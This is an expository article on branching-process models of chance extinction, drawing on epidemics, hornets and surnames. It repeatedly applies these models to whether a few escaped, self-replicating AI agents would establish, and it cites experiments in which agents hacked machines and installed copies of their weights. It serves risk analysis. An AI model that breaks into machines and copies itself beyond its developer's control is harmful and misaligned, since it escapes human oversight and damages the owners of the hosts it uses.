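# Chance extinction of small replicator introductions, and whether a few escaped AI copies would establish

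## What has to be estimated, and the terms needed

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can make further copies. Pathogens, invading insects, computer viruses and AI agents that can install themselves on new machines are all replicators. When only a few copies reach a new place, they and their descendants can die out by chance, even where conditions favour growth. The first infected traveller may recover before infecting anyone, or the first hornet queen may die in a cold week. Mathematicians have studied the chance of early extinction since the nineteenth century, and their theory is called the theory of branching processes.

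If a copy is always twice as likely to make another copy as to disappear, it leaves two successors on average. A third of such copies disappear before making any, while about one in eleven makes six or more. If each successor independently faces the same odds, the whole line dies out half the time, usually very early. Of all lines, 33% have ended after one generation, 43% after two and 47% after three.

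That figure of one half depends on how unevenly the copies reproduce, as well as on the average. *The Branching Process* (Xia, 2025), a review for biologists, tabulates extinction chances for different averages. At an average of two, the chance is 0.5 under the die-rolling pattern, which mathematicians call the geometric distribution, and only 0.203 under the Poisson distribution, where copies reproduce more evenly. *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective* (Jagers, 2009) gives an extinction chance of 0.75 at the same average for realistic family sizes among men in past centuries. So knowing only that a replicator doubles every generation isn't enough to tell whether its line is more likely to survive or die out.

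### Copies, founders and generations

Here, a *copy* counts only if it can itself make more copies. A bee colony may hold a thousand insects, but as Xia points out, if only one queen reproduces, the colony's chance of extinction is that of a single individual.

The distinction matters more with AI, because a model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) can sit on a disk indefinitely and do nothing. To replicate, an agent with access to a file system would have to copy that file and then start a new instance of itself, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes. Even a running instance counts only if it has what it needs to repeat the process. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) built their experiment around this requirement in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The agent broke into a machine and set up the weights, the prompt and the harness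 (the software through which a model acts), and a successful replica could then attack the next target. A copied file that isn't running does not belong in the count, though it may matter later if someone runs it.

A *founder* is one of the copies present at the start of an introduction, such as a hornet queen newly arrived in a country, or the first running AI copy outside its developer's control. The founders' direct successors form the first *generation*, and their successors form the second. A generation is a step of descent and can take any length of time. For hornets it takes a year. In the AI experiment, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), a small Alibaba model spread across four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after three stages, with the last copy still working. At that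 pace, nearly ten thousand AI generations would fit into one hornet generation, but the chance that the line eventually dies out could be the same for both.

### The offspring distribution and R

The *offspring distribution* is the set of probabilities that one copy makes 0, 1, 2 or more new working copies before it is removed. In Xia's invented example of 100 hornet queens, fifty leave no daughter that reproduces, thirty leave one and twenty leave two, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean of the distribution is the *reproduction number*, R, here 0.7. These hornets are certain to die out, even if one or two queens happen to produce several daughters.

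If R is one or less, the line is certain to end unless every copy leaves exactly one successor, which is the only exception according to the University of Auckland lecture notes *Extinction in Branching Processes*. If R is above one, the line can survive but is not guaranteed to.

*R0* is the value of R at the start, with no countermeasures and no shortage of hosts. For a disease, *Mathematical epidemiology* (Brauer, 2017) defines it as the number of cases that a typical infected person is expected to cause over the whole infectious period in a population where everyone is susceptible. R0 depends on the setting as well as the replicator, so it can differ greatly from place to place. The yellow-legged hornet averages 3.9 successors per queen in France, where it has one distantly related competitor, and 1.3 in South Korea, where it has seven closely related ones. If the number of successors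 follows a Poisson distribution, which the data are too thin to settle, Xia estimates that a single queen's chance of leaving no lasting line is about 0.02 in France and 0.58 in South Korea.

For AI copies, the offspring distribution would be a tally, across many running copies, of how many new machines each one put a working copy on before it crashed or someone shut it down. This is easily confused with the success rate per attempt. The smaller of the two Alibaba models that Air and colleagues tested succeeded in 33% of attempts. At that rate, if each copy managed one attempt before removal, it would produce an average of 0.33 new copies (R = 0.33), and the line would die out. If each managed ten attempts, R would be about 3.3.

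### Minor outbreaks, major outbreaks and establishment

Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2020), in *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*, simulated a disease with an R0 of 2 in a population of 1,000, starting each run from one case. In nearly every run, either 1 to 20 people or 700 to 860 people caught the disease. The small outbreaks, which die out by chance, are called *minor outbreaks*. *Major outbreaks* grow until something other than chance limits them, in this case a shortage of people left to infect. According to Southall, Ogi-Gittins and colleagues (2023), in *A practical guide to mathematical methods for estimating infectious disease outbreak risks*, the gap in size between minor and major outbreaks is clear when R0 is well above one and blurs as R0 approaches one.

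Minor outbreaks are easy to miss, and an observer who sees only the successful introductions will overestimate the chance of establishment. *The molecular epidemiology of multiple zoonotic origins of SARS-CoV-2* simulated early introductions of the virus into humans and found that 77.8% went extinct, after an average of 2.06 infections and 0.10 hospital admissions. At that rate, it would have taken about eight introductions (plausible range 2 to 23) to produce the two lineages that took hold.

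The AI equivalent of a minor outbreak might be an agent that gets onto two rented servers, both of which lose their funding before either copy spreads further. Such an outbreak may well go unnoticed. In a major outbreak, the copies would keep spreading until they ran short of machines they could break into or defenders closed the route they were using.

A "major" outbreak is one that escapes early chance extinction, regardless of how much harm it does. Thompson and colleagues use the plague in the English village of Eyam in 1665–1666 to show how much the choice of measure matters. It killed perhaps 250 to 260 of 350 villagers, yet fitted models suggest that no more than about 30 had the disease at any one time. The outbreak was catastrophic in total deaths, but it might not have crossed a severity threshold based on simultaneous cases.

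*Establishment* is growth to a size at which early chance extinction has become very unlikely. That size need not be large. With Poisson reproduction and an R of only 1.1, a lone individual's line dies out 82% of the time, but a population of 100 vanishes only if all hundred lines fail, and Xia calculates the chance of that at about four in a billion. For AI copies that follow the die-rolling pattern with an R of 2, starting with ten working copies would reduce the risk to about one in a thousand. This holds only if the ten fail independently; a single patch to a weakness they all rely on could remove them together.

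### What the basic model takes for granted

All these figures depend on copies reproducing independently, so that one copy's failure doesn't affect another's chances. They also depend on the offspring distribution being the same for every copy in every generation, and on there being enough hosts.

The assumption that hosts are plentiful is often the safest one early on. When 20 people in a population of 1,000 have caught a disease, only about one contact in fifty is with somebody who has already had it, and by then chance has usually decided whether the disease dies out or spreads. The assumption needs more care for AI, because a host has to be a machine that the copy can break into and that has the hardware to run it. Even the smaller Alibaba model needed a high-end graphics processor, and we can't assume that vulnerable machines with such hardware are plentiful.

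Textbook versions of the model also assume that each copy lives for one unit of time, reproduces and dies, so generations never overlap. Real generations do overlap, but the simplification doesn't affect whether a line ever dies out, because that depends on which copy made which, not on when. It does affect how long extinction takes.

### Why an average growth equation is not enough

The usual equations for epidemics and populations track averages. If copies appear at twice the rate at which they disappear, such an equation gives the same exponential growth curve every time for a given starting number, even a single copy, and extinction never occurs. Southall and colleagues call this kind of model "inappropriate" for the start of an outbreak, when chance contacts decide whether a major outbreak happens.

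The average is correct but misleading. In the die-rolling case, a founder has an average of 32 descendants in the fifth generation, but 49% of lines have died out by then and the survivors average 63, so 32 describes neither group well. When R is exactly one, the expected number of copies stays at one forever, even though extinction is certain. An average growth curve also doesn't reflect how unevenly copies reproduce, so it is the same for the replicator whose line dies out 20% of the time and the one whose line dies out 50% of the time.

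Brauer attributes the problem to an assumption that groups are large enough to mix evenly, which fails when there are only a few cases. As one remedy, Brauer suggests using a branching process at first and switching to the average-based equations once the epidemic is established.

### From surnames to epidemics

The theory began as an attempt to explain why family names disappear even from growing populations. In March 1845 the French statistician Jules Bienaymé asked, in *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles*, why noble and bourgeois families seemed bound to die out. His answer was essentially the modern one. If men leave fewer than one son each on average, their families die out, and at an average of exactly one they still die out, but more slowly. Above one, the chance of extinction levels off below 100%. In his example, each man had an equal chance of two sons or none,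 and he calculated that about five of 100 families would remain after 11 to 12 centuries. (The printed text has "5th generation", but his rate of three generations per century makes it about the 35th.) Bienaymé's proof has not survived under his name, though Jagers thinks it plausible that an 1847 treatise by A. A. Cournot reproduces it.

Francis Galton came to the problem independently of that result. Some writers had concluded that comfort and intellect reduce fertility, because prominent families had died out. The botanist Alphonse de Candolle had objected that chance alone removes many family names, and Galton saw that no one could infer anything about fertility from the missing names without knowing how many are lost by chance. He first tried to work out that number by hand for 10,000 people and gave up. In 1873 he set the problem in the *Educational Times*, and then turned to the clergyman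 and mathematician H. W. Watson. Watson and Galton published *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families* in 1874.

Watson found the right equation for the extinction chance but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Certain extinction is always one solution, and Watson stopped there, concluding that "All the surnames, therefore, tend to extinction". When men leave more than one son on average, the equation has a second, smaller solution, which is the true extinction chance. For an average of 1.25 sons, Watson and Galton calculated that 23.7% of names would be gone after one generation, 47.7% after five and 53.3% after ten, with the tenth generation adding only 0.6 points. The total levels off at about 55%, which is the smaller solution. They were right that a lost name never returns and that each generation brings a further chance of loss, but the surviving names soon have so many bearers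 that further losses shrink towards zero.

Watson also admitted that the distribution of family sizes would change over time, but he thought it would change too slowly to spoil the general conclusions. Bienaymé, by contrast, had argued that over the long run the average family size must sometimes have been above one and sometimes below, because he supposed the earth held so few people after some 200 generations.

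The mistake went uncorrected for more than fifty years. In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane took up the question in genetics, asking what happens to a new mutation that starts in a single individual. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears; if its carriers leave 1% more offspring than the rest of a stable population, it is lost about 98 times in 100. Jagers judged that Haldane had the theory basically right, and J. F. Steffensen published a fully correct statement in 1930.

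Work on epidemics came later, when Peter Whittle derived in 1955 the chance that a disease causes only a minor outbreak. *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models* restates his result in its simplest form. With one initial case, the chance is one divided by R0, and each additional initial case multiplies it by that fraction again. With an R0 of 2 and one initial case, the chance is one-half, as in the die-rolling example.

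An estimate for any new replicator starts with this kind of calculation, using the best offspring distribution available. The next step is to test the assumptions, for instance whether copies do worse when they are few, or whether one event could hit all of them. Countermeasures such as isolation and tracing come next, because they change the offspring distribution. The calculated odds can then be checked against past records, including those of computer viruses that never spread. It is worth estimating the odds that a handful of escaped AI copies would establish only after that check.

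## Calculating the chance that a line dies out

A line dies out if the founder makes no new copies, or if the line of every copy it makes dies out in turn. Suppose the founder makes three. Each of the three starts a line with the same extinction chance, q, as the founder's own. Because copies reproduce independently, the chance that all three lines end is q × q × q. Weighting each possible number of successors by its probability gives an equation for q:

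q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

Here p₀ is the chance that a copy leaves no successors, p₁ the chance that it leaves exactly one, and so on. The right-hand side is the *generating function* of the offspring distribution, written f(s) for any s from 0 to 1. If each successor's line fails with chance s, f(s) is the chance that all of a copy's successors' lines fail. The equation for q is therefore q = f(q).

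Generating functions are older than the theory of branching processes. According to *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, they go back to De Moivre in the eighteenth century, and the geneticist R. A. Fisher used one in 1922, five years before Haldane's calculation, to study whether a new mutation survives.

For example, a replicator that leaves no successors a quarter of the time, one a quarter of the time and two half the time has an R of 1.25. The equation q = 0.25 + 0.25q + 0.5q² has two solutions, 0.5 and 1. The extinction chance is the smaller one, 0.5.

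### Why the smaller solution is correct

The number 1 always solves the equation, because the probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1. Watson stopped at this solution in 1874. Calculating the chance of extinction one generation at a time, as *A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (Miller, 2018) does, helps show why this solution is usually wrong.

The chance that the line ends within one generation is p₀, which is f(0). For it to end within two, the line of each of the founder's successors must end within one, which has probability f(p₀). Applying f to each result gives the chance for one more generation. In the example, the first four results are 0.25, 0.34, 0.40 and 0.43, and later ones continue to rise towards 0.5.

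The sequence starts at zero and can never exceed 0.5, the smallest solution. Since f(s) rises with s, putting in a number no greater than 0.5 gives a result no greater than f(0.5), which is 0.5. The University of Auckland notes use this argument to prove that q is always the smallest non-negative solution.

A graph of f(s) against s, for s from 0 to 1, shows when a solution below 1 exists. The solutions are the values of s where the curve meets the diagonal line on which height equals s. The curve starts at height p₀ on the left and gets steeper until it ends at height 1 on the right, where its slope is R.

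If R is above one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal as it reaches the corner, so it lies below the diagonal just before the corner. But it starts above the diagonal on the left (provided some copies leave no successors), so it has to cross the diagonal somewhere in between, at q.

If R is one or less, the curve is never steeper than the diagonal between 0 and 1. It therefore stays above the diagonal until they meet at 1, and extinction is certain. The one exception is when every copy leaves exactly one successor. The curve then lies along the diagonal, so every number from 0 to 1 is a solution, and the smallest is zero, which means the line never dies out.

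### Three replicators with the same average

For most offspring distributions, q has no simple formula, but a spreadsheet can find it in a minute by applying f repeatedly, starting from zero. The table shows this calculation for three replicators, all with R = 2. The first follows the Poisson distribution, for which f(s) = e^(2(s − 1)). The second, which Miller uses in simulations, leaves three successors two-thirds of the time and none otherwise, so f(s) = 1/3 + (2/3)s³. The third follows the geometric, or die-rolling, distribution, for which f(s) = 1/(3 − 2s).

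| Chance that the line has ended | Poisson | None or three | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 generation | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After 2 generations | 0.177 | 0.358 | 0.429 |
| After 3 generations | 0.193 | 0.364 | 0.467 |
| After 5 generations | 0.202 | 0.366 | 0.492 |
| Ever (q) | 0.203 | 0.366 | 0.500 |

The second and third replicators are equally likely to fail at the first step, but their risks differ after that. A geometric founder that gets past the first step often has only one or two successors, so its line is still in danger, whereas a none-or-three founder that gets past it always has three.

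### When copying and removal happen at steady rates

The rates at which copies multiply and disappear are sometimes easier to estimate than the full offspring distribution. Southall and colleagues show that if each copy makes new copies and disappears at constant rates, whatever its age, its number of successors follows the geometric distribution. This is because the odds that a copy will replicate again before it is removed are always the same, and its successors are the copies it makes before then.

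They also derive q by looking only at the first event. If it is a removal, the line has ended. If it is a copying, there are now two copies, and both of their lines must fail. So q equals the chance that removal comes first, plus q² times the chance that copying comes first. The solutions are 1 and

q = removal rate ÷ copying rate,

and the second applies whenever copying is the faster of the two. Since R is the copying rate divided by the removal rate, this is Whittle's result that q = 1/R. For instance, if an AI copy installed a new working copy every five days on average and lasted 20 days on average, R would be 4 and q would be one quarter. Doubling both rates would settle the line's fate in half the time without changing the odds.

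With a constant removal rate, lifetimes vary widely, so many copies vanish almost at once and a few last very long. More regular lifetimes make extinction less likely. Southall and colleagues model them by having each infected person pass through several stages before recovery. When R0 is 2, their equations give an extinction chance of 0.5 with one stage and 0.38 with two. The chance approaches the Poisson figure of 0.203 as the number of stages grows and lifetimes become nearly identical.

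The founder's age then matters too. In the two-stage version, an infected traveller who arrives already in the second stage has less time left to infect anyone, so the extinction chance is 0.62 instead of 0.38. Under constant rates the founder's age makes no difference, because an old copy has the same prospects as a new one.

### Several founders

With n founders, the introduction fails only if all n lines fail. If they fail independently, the chance is q multiplied by itself n times, or qⁿ. To bring the risk of failure down to some chosen level c, the number of founders has to be at least

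n = ln(c) ÷ ln(q),

rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next table gives the number needed for a 1% risk of failure.

| R | q, Poisson | Founders needed | q, geometric | Founders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 24 | 0.91 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 6 | 0.67 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 2 | 0.33 | 5 |

Southall and colleagues point out that the rule also holds for founders that arrive at different times, as long as conditions stay the same. Repeated introductions can therefore make establishment likely even when each one will probably fail. Travellers brought SARS-CoV-2 into the UK more than 1,000 times between January and June 2020, and only some of those arrivals started lasting chains of infection. If each of 1,000 arrivals had only a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them would fail would be about one in 23,000.

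When founders differ, each has its own q, and the chance that all their lines die out is the product of those values. In an example from Southall and colleagues, an infected child infects an average of 1.5 other children and 0.35 adults, while an infected adult infects an average of 0.35 children and 0.8 other adults. Solving one equation for each group gives a 42% chance of a major outbreak if the first case is a child and 26% if it is an adult, although R0 for the mixed population is about 1.6. A single R for the whole population can therefore mislead when the founder is not typical, as might happen if the first escaped AI copy ran on an unusually well-connected server.

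The formula qⁿ fails if founders share a weakness that could eliminate them all at once, or if copies do worse when few others are around (an Allee effect). It then usually underestimates the chance that a small group of founders dies out.

### When R is only just above one

If R barely exceeds one, the curve and the diagonal cross very close to the corner, and a simple approximation replaces the equation. Write the survival chance, 1 − q, as x. Near the corner, f(1 − x) is approximately 1 − Rx + ½vx², where v is the variance of the offspring distribution, a standard measure of how widely the number of successors varies around its mean. Setting this equal to 1 − x and solving gives

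survival chance ≈ 2(R − 1) ÷ v.

So near the threshold, a line's chance of survival depends only on the variance in the number of offspring and how far the mean exceeds one. Doubling that excess doubles the chance, and doubling the variance halves it.

Geneticists call the Poisson version Haldane's formula. They write R as 1 + s, where s is the advantage that a mutation gives its carriers (not the s in f(s)). The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, which is close to one here, so the survival chance is about 2s. According to *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, this assumes Poisson-distributed offspring numbers, a resident population of constant size and an s far below one half. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general rule, 2s divided by the offspring variance, for a mutation that arises once in a large population of constant size.

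Haldane's approximation quickly becomes less accurate as R rises above 1. Bürger (2026), in *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes*, gives the next term for the Poisson case, which makes the survival chance about 2s − (8/3)s². When R is 1.1, Haldane's formula gives 20%, Bürger's correction gives 17.3% and the exact answer is 17.6%. When R is 1.5, Haldane's formula gives 100%, but the true figure is 58%.

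Further from the threshold, even the mean and variance together don't determine the chance of extinction. In the first table, the Poisson replicator and the none-or-three replicator both have a mean and variance of 2, but their extinction chances are 0.20 and 0.37. When R is well above one, the probability of leaving no successors deserves particular attention, because it is the first step of the calculation and q can never be lower than it.

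### Why introductions end up either small or large

Each additional copy multiplies the chance of extinction by q. For a geometric replicator with R = 2, that chance falls from 50% with one copy to 3% with five. A line that reaches even a modest size therefore almost always keeps growing until it runs short of hosts, and most lines that die out do so before reaching that size.

Miller ran half a million simulations for each of several combinations of offspring distribution, R0 and population size. Small outbreaks reached about the same sizes in populations of 100 and 1,000, because they ended long before the number of available hosts mattered. The offspring distribution affected how often large outbreaks happened but not the proportion of the population they infected, which depended on R0.

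Southall and colleagues see the same division in the recorded Ebola outbreaks from 1976 to 2020, many of which were small and two very large. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because health workers fought those outbreaks, and some of the small ones may have ended through isolation and contact tracing rather than luck.

Miller argues that a response scaled to the average outbreak will almost never be the right size, since it is too big if the disease has died out and too small if it has taken hold. Uneven reproduction widens the gap between these two outcomes. With R = 2, lines that survive to the fifth generation average 40 copies for the Poisson replicator and 63 for the geometric one, which is more likely to die out.

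### How large and how long failed introductions get

A line that happens to die out looks like the line of a weaker replicator. Copies that left many successors are rare in such lines, because every one of those successors' lines must also have died out. Given that the line dies out, the chance that a copy left k successors changes from pₖ to pₖ × qᵏ ÷ q. For the geometric replicator with R = 2, this raises the chance of leaving no successors from one-third to two-thirds and lowers the average number of successors from 2 to one half.

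The new average is always below one. Bürger gives it as the slope of the curve f at the point q, which is R × q for Poisson offspring and 1/R for geometric offspring. Okada and Nishiura (2026), in *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multitype Galton-Watson process*, prove the corresponding result for populations with several types of host. Under constant rates, the change swaps the copying rate and the removal rate.

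Miller shows that when R is below one, a single founder's line contains 1/(1 − R) copies on average, counting the founder. The same formula gives the expected size of a failed outbreak when R is above one, if R is replaced by the lower average number of offspring in lines that die out. For R = 2, the expected size is 2 copies with geometric offspring and 1.7 with Poisson offspring. For R = 4 with geometric offspring, it is only 1.3. Failed outbreaks are smaller when R is higher because the lines that die out usually do so very early.

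Miller also gives a formula for the chance of each outbreak size. The j copies in a finished outbreak must have produced exactly j − 1 successors between them. The chance of an outbreak of exactly j copies is the chance that j draws from the offspring distribution add up to j − 1, divided by j. The division is needed because only one in j of the possible orderings describes a real family tree. Among failed lines of the geometric replicator with R = 2, two-thirds consist of the founder alone, 94% contain five copies or fewer, and 98% contain ten or fewer.

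The lines that die out are also short-lived. By the formula in the Auckland notes, a third of them are still alive after one generation, one-seventh after two and about 3% after four. They last 1.6 generations on average, counting the founder's own. Bürger shows how to calculate when the danger has passed, meaning when the share of lines still alive is within 1% of the share that will survive for good. This takes six generations for the geometric replicator with R = 2 and 48 with R = 1.1.

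When R is close to the threshold of one, the lines that fail produce many more copies and take much longer to die out. With geometric offspring and R = 1.1, the average failed line contains 11 copies. When R is exactly one, every line eventually dies out, but about one in a hundred survives for 100 generations, and the average time to extinction is infinite. If a small group of copies has neither grown nor vanished over many generations, R is probably close to one, and the group could still die out.

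Failed introductions by themselves are weak evidence about whether a replicator is dangerous. *Modelling the Effects of Treatment Failure on the Minor Outbreak Duration* notes that outbreaks can fizzle out both above and below the threshold. With geometric offspring, failed outbreaks have the same distribution of sizes whether R is 2 or one half. Miller describes how researchers use outbreak sizes to estimate R for diseases that had caused several small outbreaks but no large epidemic, such as Nipah and H5N1 avian influenza. In the geometric case, the sizes of failed outbreaks can't distinguish the two values of R, but how often introductions take off can. Ten introductions in a row would all fail about once in a thousand times if R were 2, and every time if R were one half. That comparison requires a count of all introductions, including those that nobody noticed.

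### When to declare that a replicator has established

The formula for founders also applies when copies are already running. Each current copy can be treated as a new founder, since its past doesn't affect its future. Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, use this reasoning to define an *outbreak threshold*, the number of infected people above which a disease is very unlikely to die out by chance.

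Their basic formula is 1/ln(R0), which is 4.5 people when R0 is 1.25. They describe it as an order of magnitude only, and it is too low to use as a test of establishment. Whatever the value of R0, an outbreak of exactly that size still has a 37% chance of dying out. The better course is to choose an acceptable risk of being wrong, c, and use

threshold = −ln(c) ÷ ln(R0).

For a 1% risk of extinction, the threshold is 4.6/ln(R0), which is 21 people when R0 is 1.25 and 7 when it is 2. This formula assumes that the number of offspring follows a geometric distribution. For any other distribution, −ln(q) replaces ln(R0), where q is the solution to the full equation. At the same R0, more uneven reproduction raises the threshold.

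The number to compare with the threshold is the number of copies active now. Copies that have already disappeared can't keep the line going. Hartfield and Alizon offer two corrections for imperfect information:

- If surveillance detects only a fraction of active cases, the threshold for detected cases shrinks by that fraction. With one case in three detected, 7 known cases would correspond to a true threshold of 21.
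- If reports arrive late, the outbreak has grown in the meantime, so the threshold for reported cases is lower. With cases doubling every two days and reports four days old, it falls to a quarter.

Both corrections rely on averages, and with so few cases the true number could easily be well above or below the estimate. If a mistake would have serious consequences, it makes sense to act before reaching the corrected threshold.

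An outbreak can soon grow too large to have much chance of dying out. Hartfield and Alizon (2017), in *Correction*, give the number of infections at which the chance of extinction falls to 0.1%. For the smallpox that escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1966, the threshold is 19 infections, assuming an R0 of 1.6 and uneven transmission. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, it is 54, assuming an R0 of 1.63 and much more uneven transmission. Both thresholds are about twice the figures first printed. Solving q = f(q) directly gives the same answers.

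In Birmingham, doctors did not recognise smallpox until about the 45th case, when an epidemic was already under way. When the virus escaped there again in 1978, health workers quickly isolated the first patient and the one person that patient had infected, and the outbreak went no further. In Singapore, officials had found 57 cases by the time they imposed strict controls. That looked far too late under the original threshold of 27, but it is less clear whether it was too late under the corrected one, because some of the 57 patients were no longer infectious and an unknown number of other cases had gone undetected.

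The threshold of 1/ln(R0) cases is only meaningful if there are enough hosts for an outbreak to reach it. Hartfield and Alizon calculate that R0 has to exceed 1.06 for an outbreak to grow that large in a population of 10,000, and 1.34 in a population of 100. For AI copies, the relevant population is the number of suitable machines.

Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee permanence. Unless R0 is close to one, the threshold tends to be around 5 to 20 infected people, whereas a disease can need a population of hundreds of thousands to persist after its first large wave.

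### Establishment and severity are different questions

The standard estimate gives the chance that an outbreak escapes early extinction, but health officials often want to know whether it will overwhelm them. Thompson and colleagues compare this estimate with the chance of a severe epidemic under three practical definitions: too many people infected at once, too many infected in total, or an outbreak that lasts too long.

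When R0 is well above one, the answers often agree, because almost every outbreak that escapes early extinction passes any reasonable limit. But they can also differ greatly. In a town of 1,000 people with an R0 of 2 and a single first case, the chance of a major outbreak is 50%. If the town has 250 hospital beds and an epidemic counts as severe when they run out, the chance of a severe epidemic is practically zero, because a major outbreak in that model infects most of the town but only about 150 people are ill at its peak.

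When R0 is close to one, the chance that the number of people infected at once exceeds a given limit falls steadily as the limit rises. Thompson and colleagues calculated this chance for a disease that people can catch repeatedly, and the standard estimate matched it at only one limit. The estimate held over a wider range of limits when the limit was on total infections or the length of the outbreak. Inaccuracy when R0 is close to one matters because control measures often aim to push R below one and may leave it only slightly above.

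The definitions can also conflict. Treatment may reduce the total number of infections while making an outbreak last longer, so it could lower the risk by one measure and raise it by another. Officials need the total number of infections to stockpile drugs and the peak number to plan hospital wards. The UK government spent £424 million on about 40 million units of influenza antivirals between 2006 and 2013, and needed only 2.4 million of them.

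If the limit is very low, the standard estimate instead understates the danger. For a geometric replicator with R = 2, a single founder's line has a 54% chance of reaching at least five copies in total but a 50% chance of establishing, because some lines reach five and then die out. The gap is largest when one copy is enough to cause harm. An escaped AI agent that could do serious damage from the first machine it reached would be dangerous even if its line were certain to die out.

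## Measuring how unevenly copies reproduce

The Poisson and geometric distributions give very different extinction chances at the same R, and many real replicators reproduce far more unevenly than either one predicts. Epidemiologists cover the whole range with the *negative binomial distribution*, which has two parameters, the mean R and the *dispersion* k. When k is small, most copies leave no successors and a few leave many.

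The negative binomial distribution arises if copies differ in how many successors they are likely to produce. An AI copy on an isolated machine might average almost none, while one on a server full of other machines' passwords might average dozens. Suppose these averages follow a gamma distribution (a flexible curve for positive quantities) with mean R and shape k, and each copy's actual number of successors follows a Poisson distribution around its own average. The number of successors per copy, taken across all copies, is then negative binomial. This distribution is Poisson if every copy has the same average, which corresponds to infinite k, and geometric if k is 1.

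The variance is R + R²/k, and the chance that a copy leaves no successors is (1 + R/k)^(−k). The extinction equation q = f(q) becomes

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k).

The table gives the results for R = 2.

| k | Copies leaving none | Copies leaving ten or more | q | Founders needed for a 1% risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (Poisson) | 14% | 0.005% | 0.20 | 3 |
| 1 (geometric) | 33% | 1.7% | 0.50 | 7 |
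| 0.5 | 45% | 3.7% | 0.64 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 62% | 6.0% | 0.81 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 74% | 6.3% | 0.89 | 40 |

When k is 0.1, the 6% of copies that leave ten or more successors produce 69% of the next generation. A founder is unlikely to be one of them, so most introductions fail, usually because the founder leaves no successors. A line survives if one of its copies leaves many successors before the line dies out. If the founder leaves 20, for instance, the chance of extinction falls from 89% to 10%.

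The same large spreaders make successful introductions grow very fast. Only 12% of lines with a k of 0.1 survive to the fifth generation, but those lines average about 270 copies, compared with 63 for surviving lines of the geometric replicator and 40 for those of the Poisson one.

### Superspreading in real outbreaks

*Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues, 2005) brought this model into wide use. It fitted the model to records of who infected whom for eight diseases that spread by direct contact. For the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore, before strict controls, it estimated an R of 1.63 and a k of 0.16. With those values, 73% of patients would be expected to infect fewer than one other person each, and 6% more than eight. A single case would fail to start a major outbreak 88% of the time, compared with 34% if the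 number of infections per case followed a Poisson distribution with the same R.

Their estimates of k for other diseases included 0.23 for measles in the United States, 0.37 for smallpox in Europe, 0.58 for monkeypox, 1.37 for pneumonic plague and 5.1 for Ebola in Uganda. Superspreading was therefore a normal feature of many diseases besides SARS, though its strength varied a lot.

They also proposed defining a superspreader as someone who infects more people than 99% of cases would if everyone were equally infectious. With an R of 2, that means infecting seven or more people. About one case in 200 would qualify under Poisson reproduction, compared with about one in eleven when k is 0.1.

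Later work broadly supports the finding. *Replicating superspreader dynamics with compartmental models* fitted the distribution to 16 outbreak data sets and found considerable unevenness in all of them, with k ranging from 0.03 for MERS to 0.85 for one COVID-19 data set.

### Estimating R and k from traced cases

The most direct method is to trace who infected whom and count each case's successors, including the zeros. The average count is the estimate of R. A rough estimate of k is

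k ≈ R² ÷ (variance − R).

If the counts average 2 and have a variance of 42, k is about 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1. The variance depends heavily on the few largest counts, so researchers usually prefer maximum likelihood, which finds the R and k that make the recorded counts most probable.

Contact tracing can also be inaccurate, because investigators may fail to link everyone infected at a crowded event to one source. Tracing data from Shenzhen early in the COVID-19 pandemic gave an R of 0.4 and a k of 0.58. Endo, Abbott and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* that missed superspreading events may have made the R estimate too low and the k estimate too high.

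### Estimating them from the sizes of small clusters

Often nobody knows who infected whom, but the total size of each outbreak is on record. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) shows how to estimate both R and k from the sizes alone of chains that died out.

Every case in a chain except the first came from another case, so we can estimate R as the share of all cases that caught the disease from another person. Investigators tracking monkeypox in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo found 209 cases from 1980 to 1984. They judged that 147 had come from animals and the other 62 from people, which gives an R of 62 ÷ 209, or 0.30.

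The estimate of k comes from the spread of the sizes. At the same R, a smaller k produces more isolated cases and more large chains, with fewer of middling size. Putting the negative binomial into Miller's formula for outbreak sizes gives the chance that a chain contains exactly j cases:

[Γ(kj + j − 1) ÷ (Γ(kj) × Γ(j + 1))] × (R/k)^(j − 1) ÷ (1 + R/k)^(kj + j − 1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. *Epidemic Risk from Cholera Introductions into Mexico* uses the same formula and notes that it holds whether R is above or below one. A computer can multiply these chances together for all the recorded chains and search for the k that gives the largest product.

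For monkeypox, chain sizes alone gave a k of 0.36 (95% interval 0.14 to 2.57), and traced cases gave a more precise estimate of 0.33 (0.17 to 0.75). Both methods gave the same estimate of R, with the same 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith therefore recommend recording the sizes of more chains over tracing a few in detail when money is short and the aim is to detect a change in R.

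Genetic data can also replace case investigation. *Estimating Re and overdispersion in secondary cases* grouped coronavirus samples with identical sequences in Switzerland, Denmark and Germany in 2021, and estimated from the group sizes that k was typically between 0.1 and 0.5.

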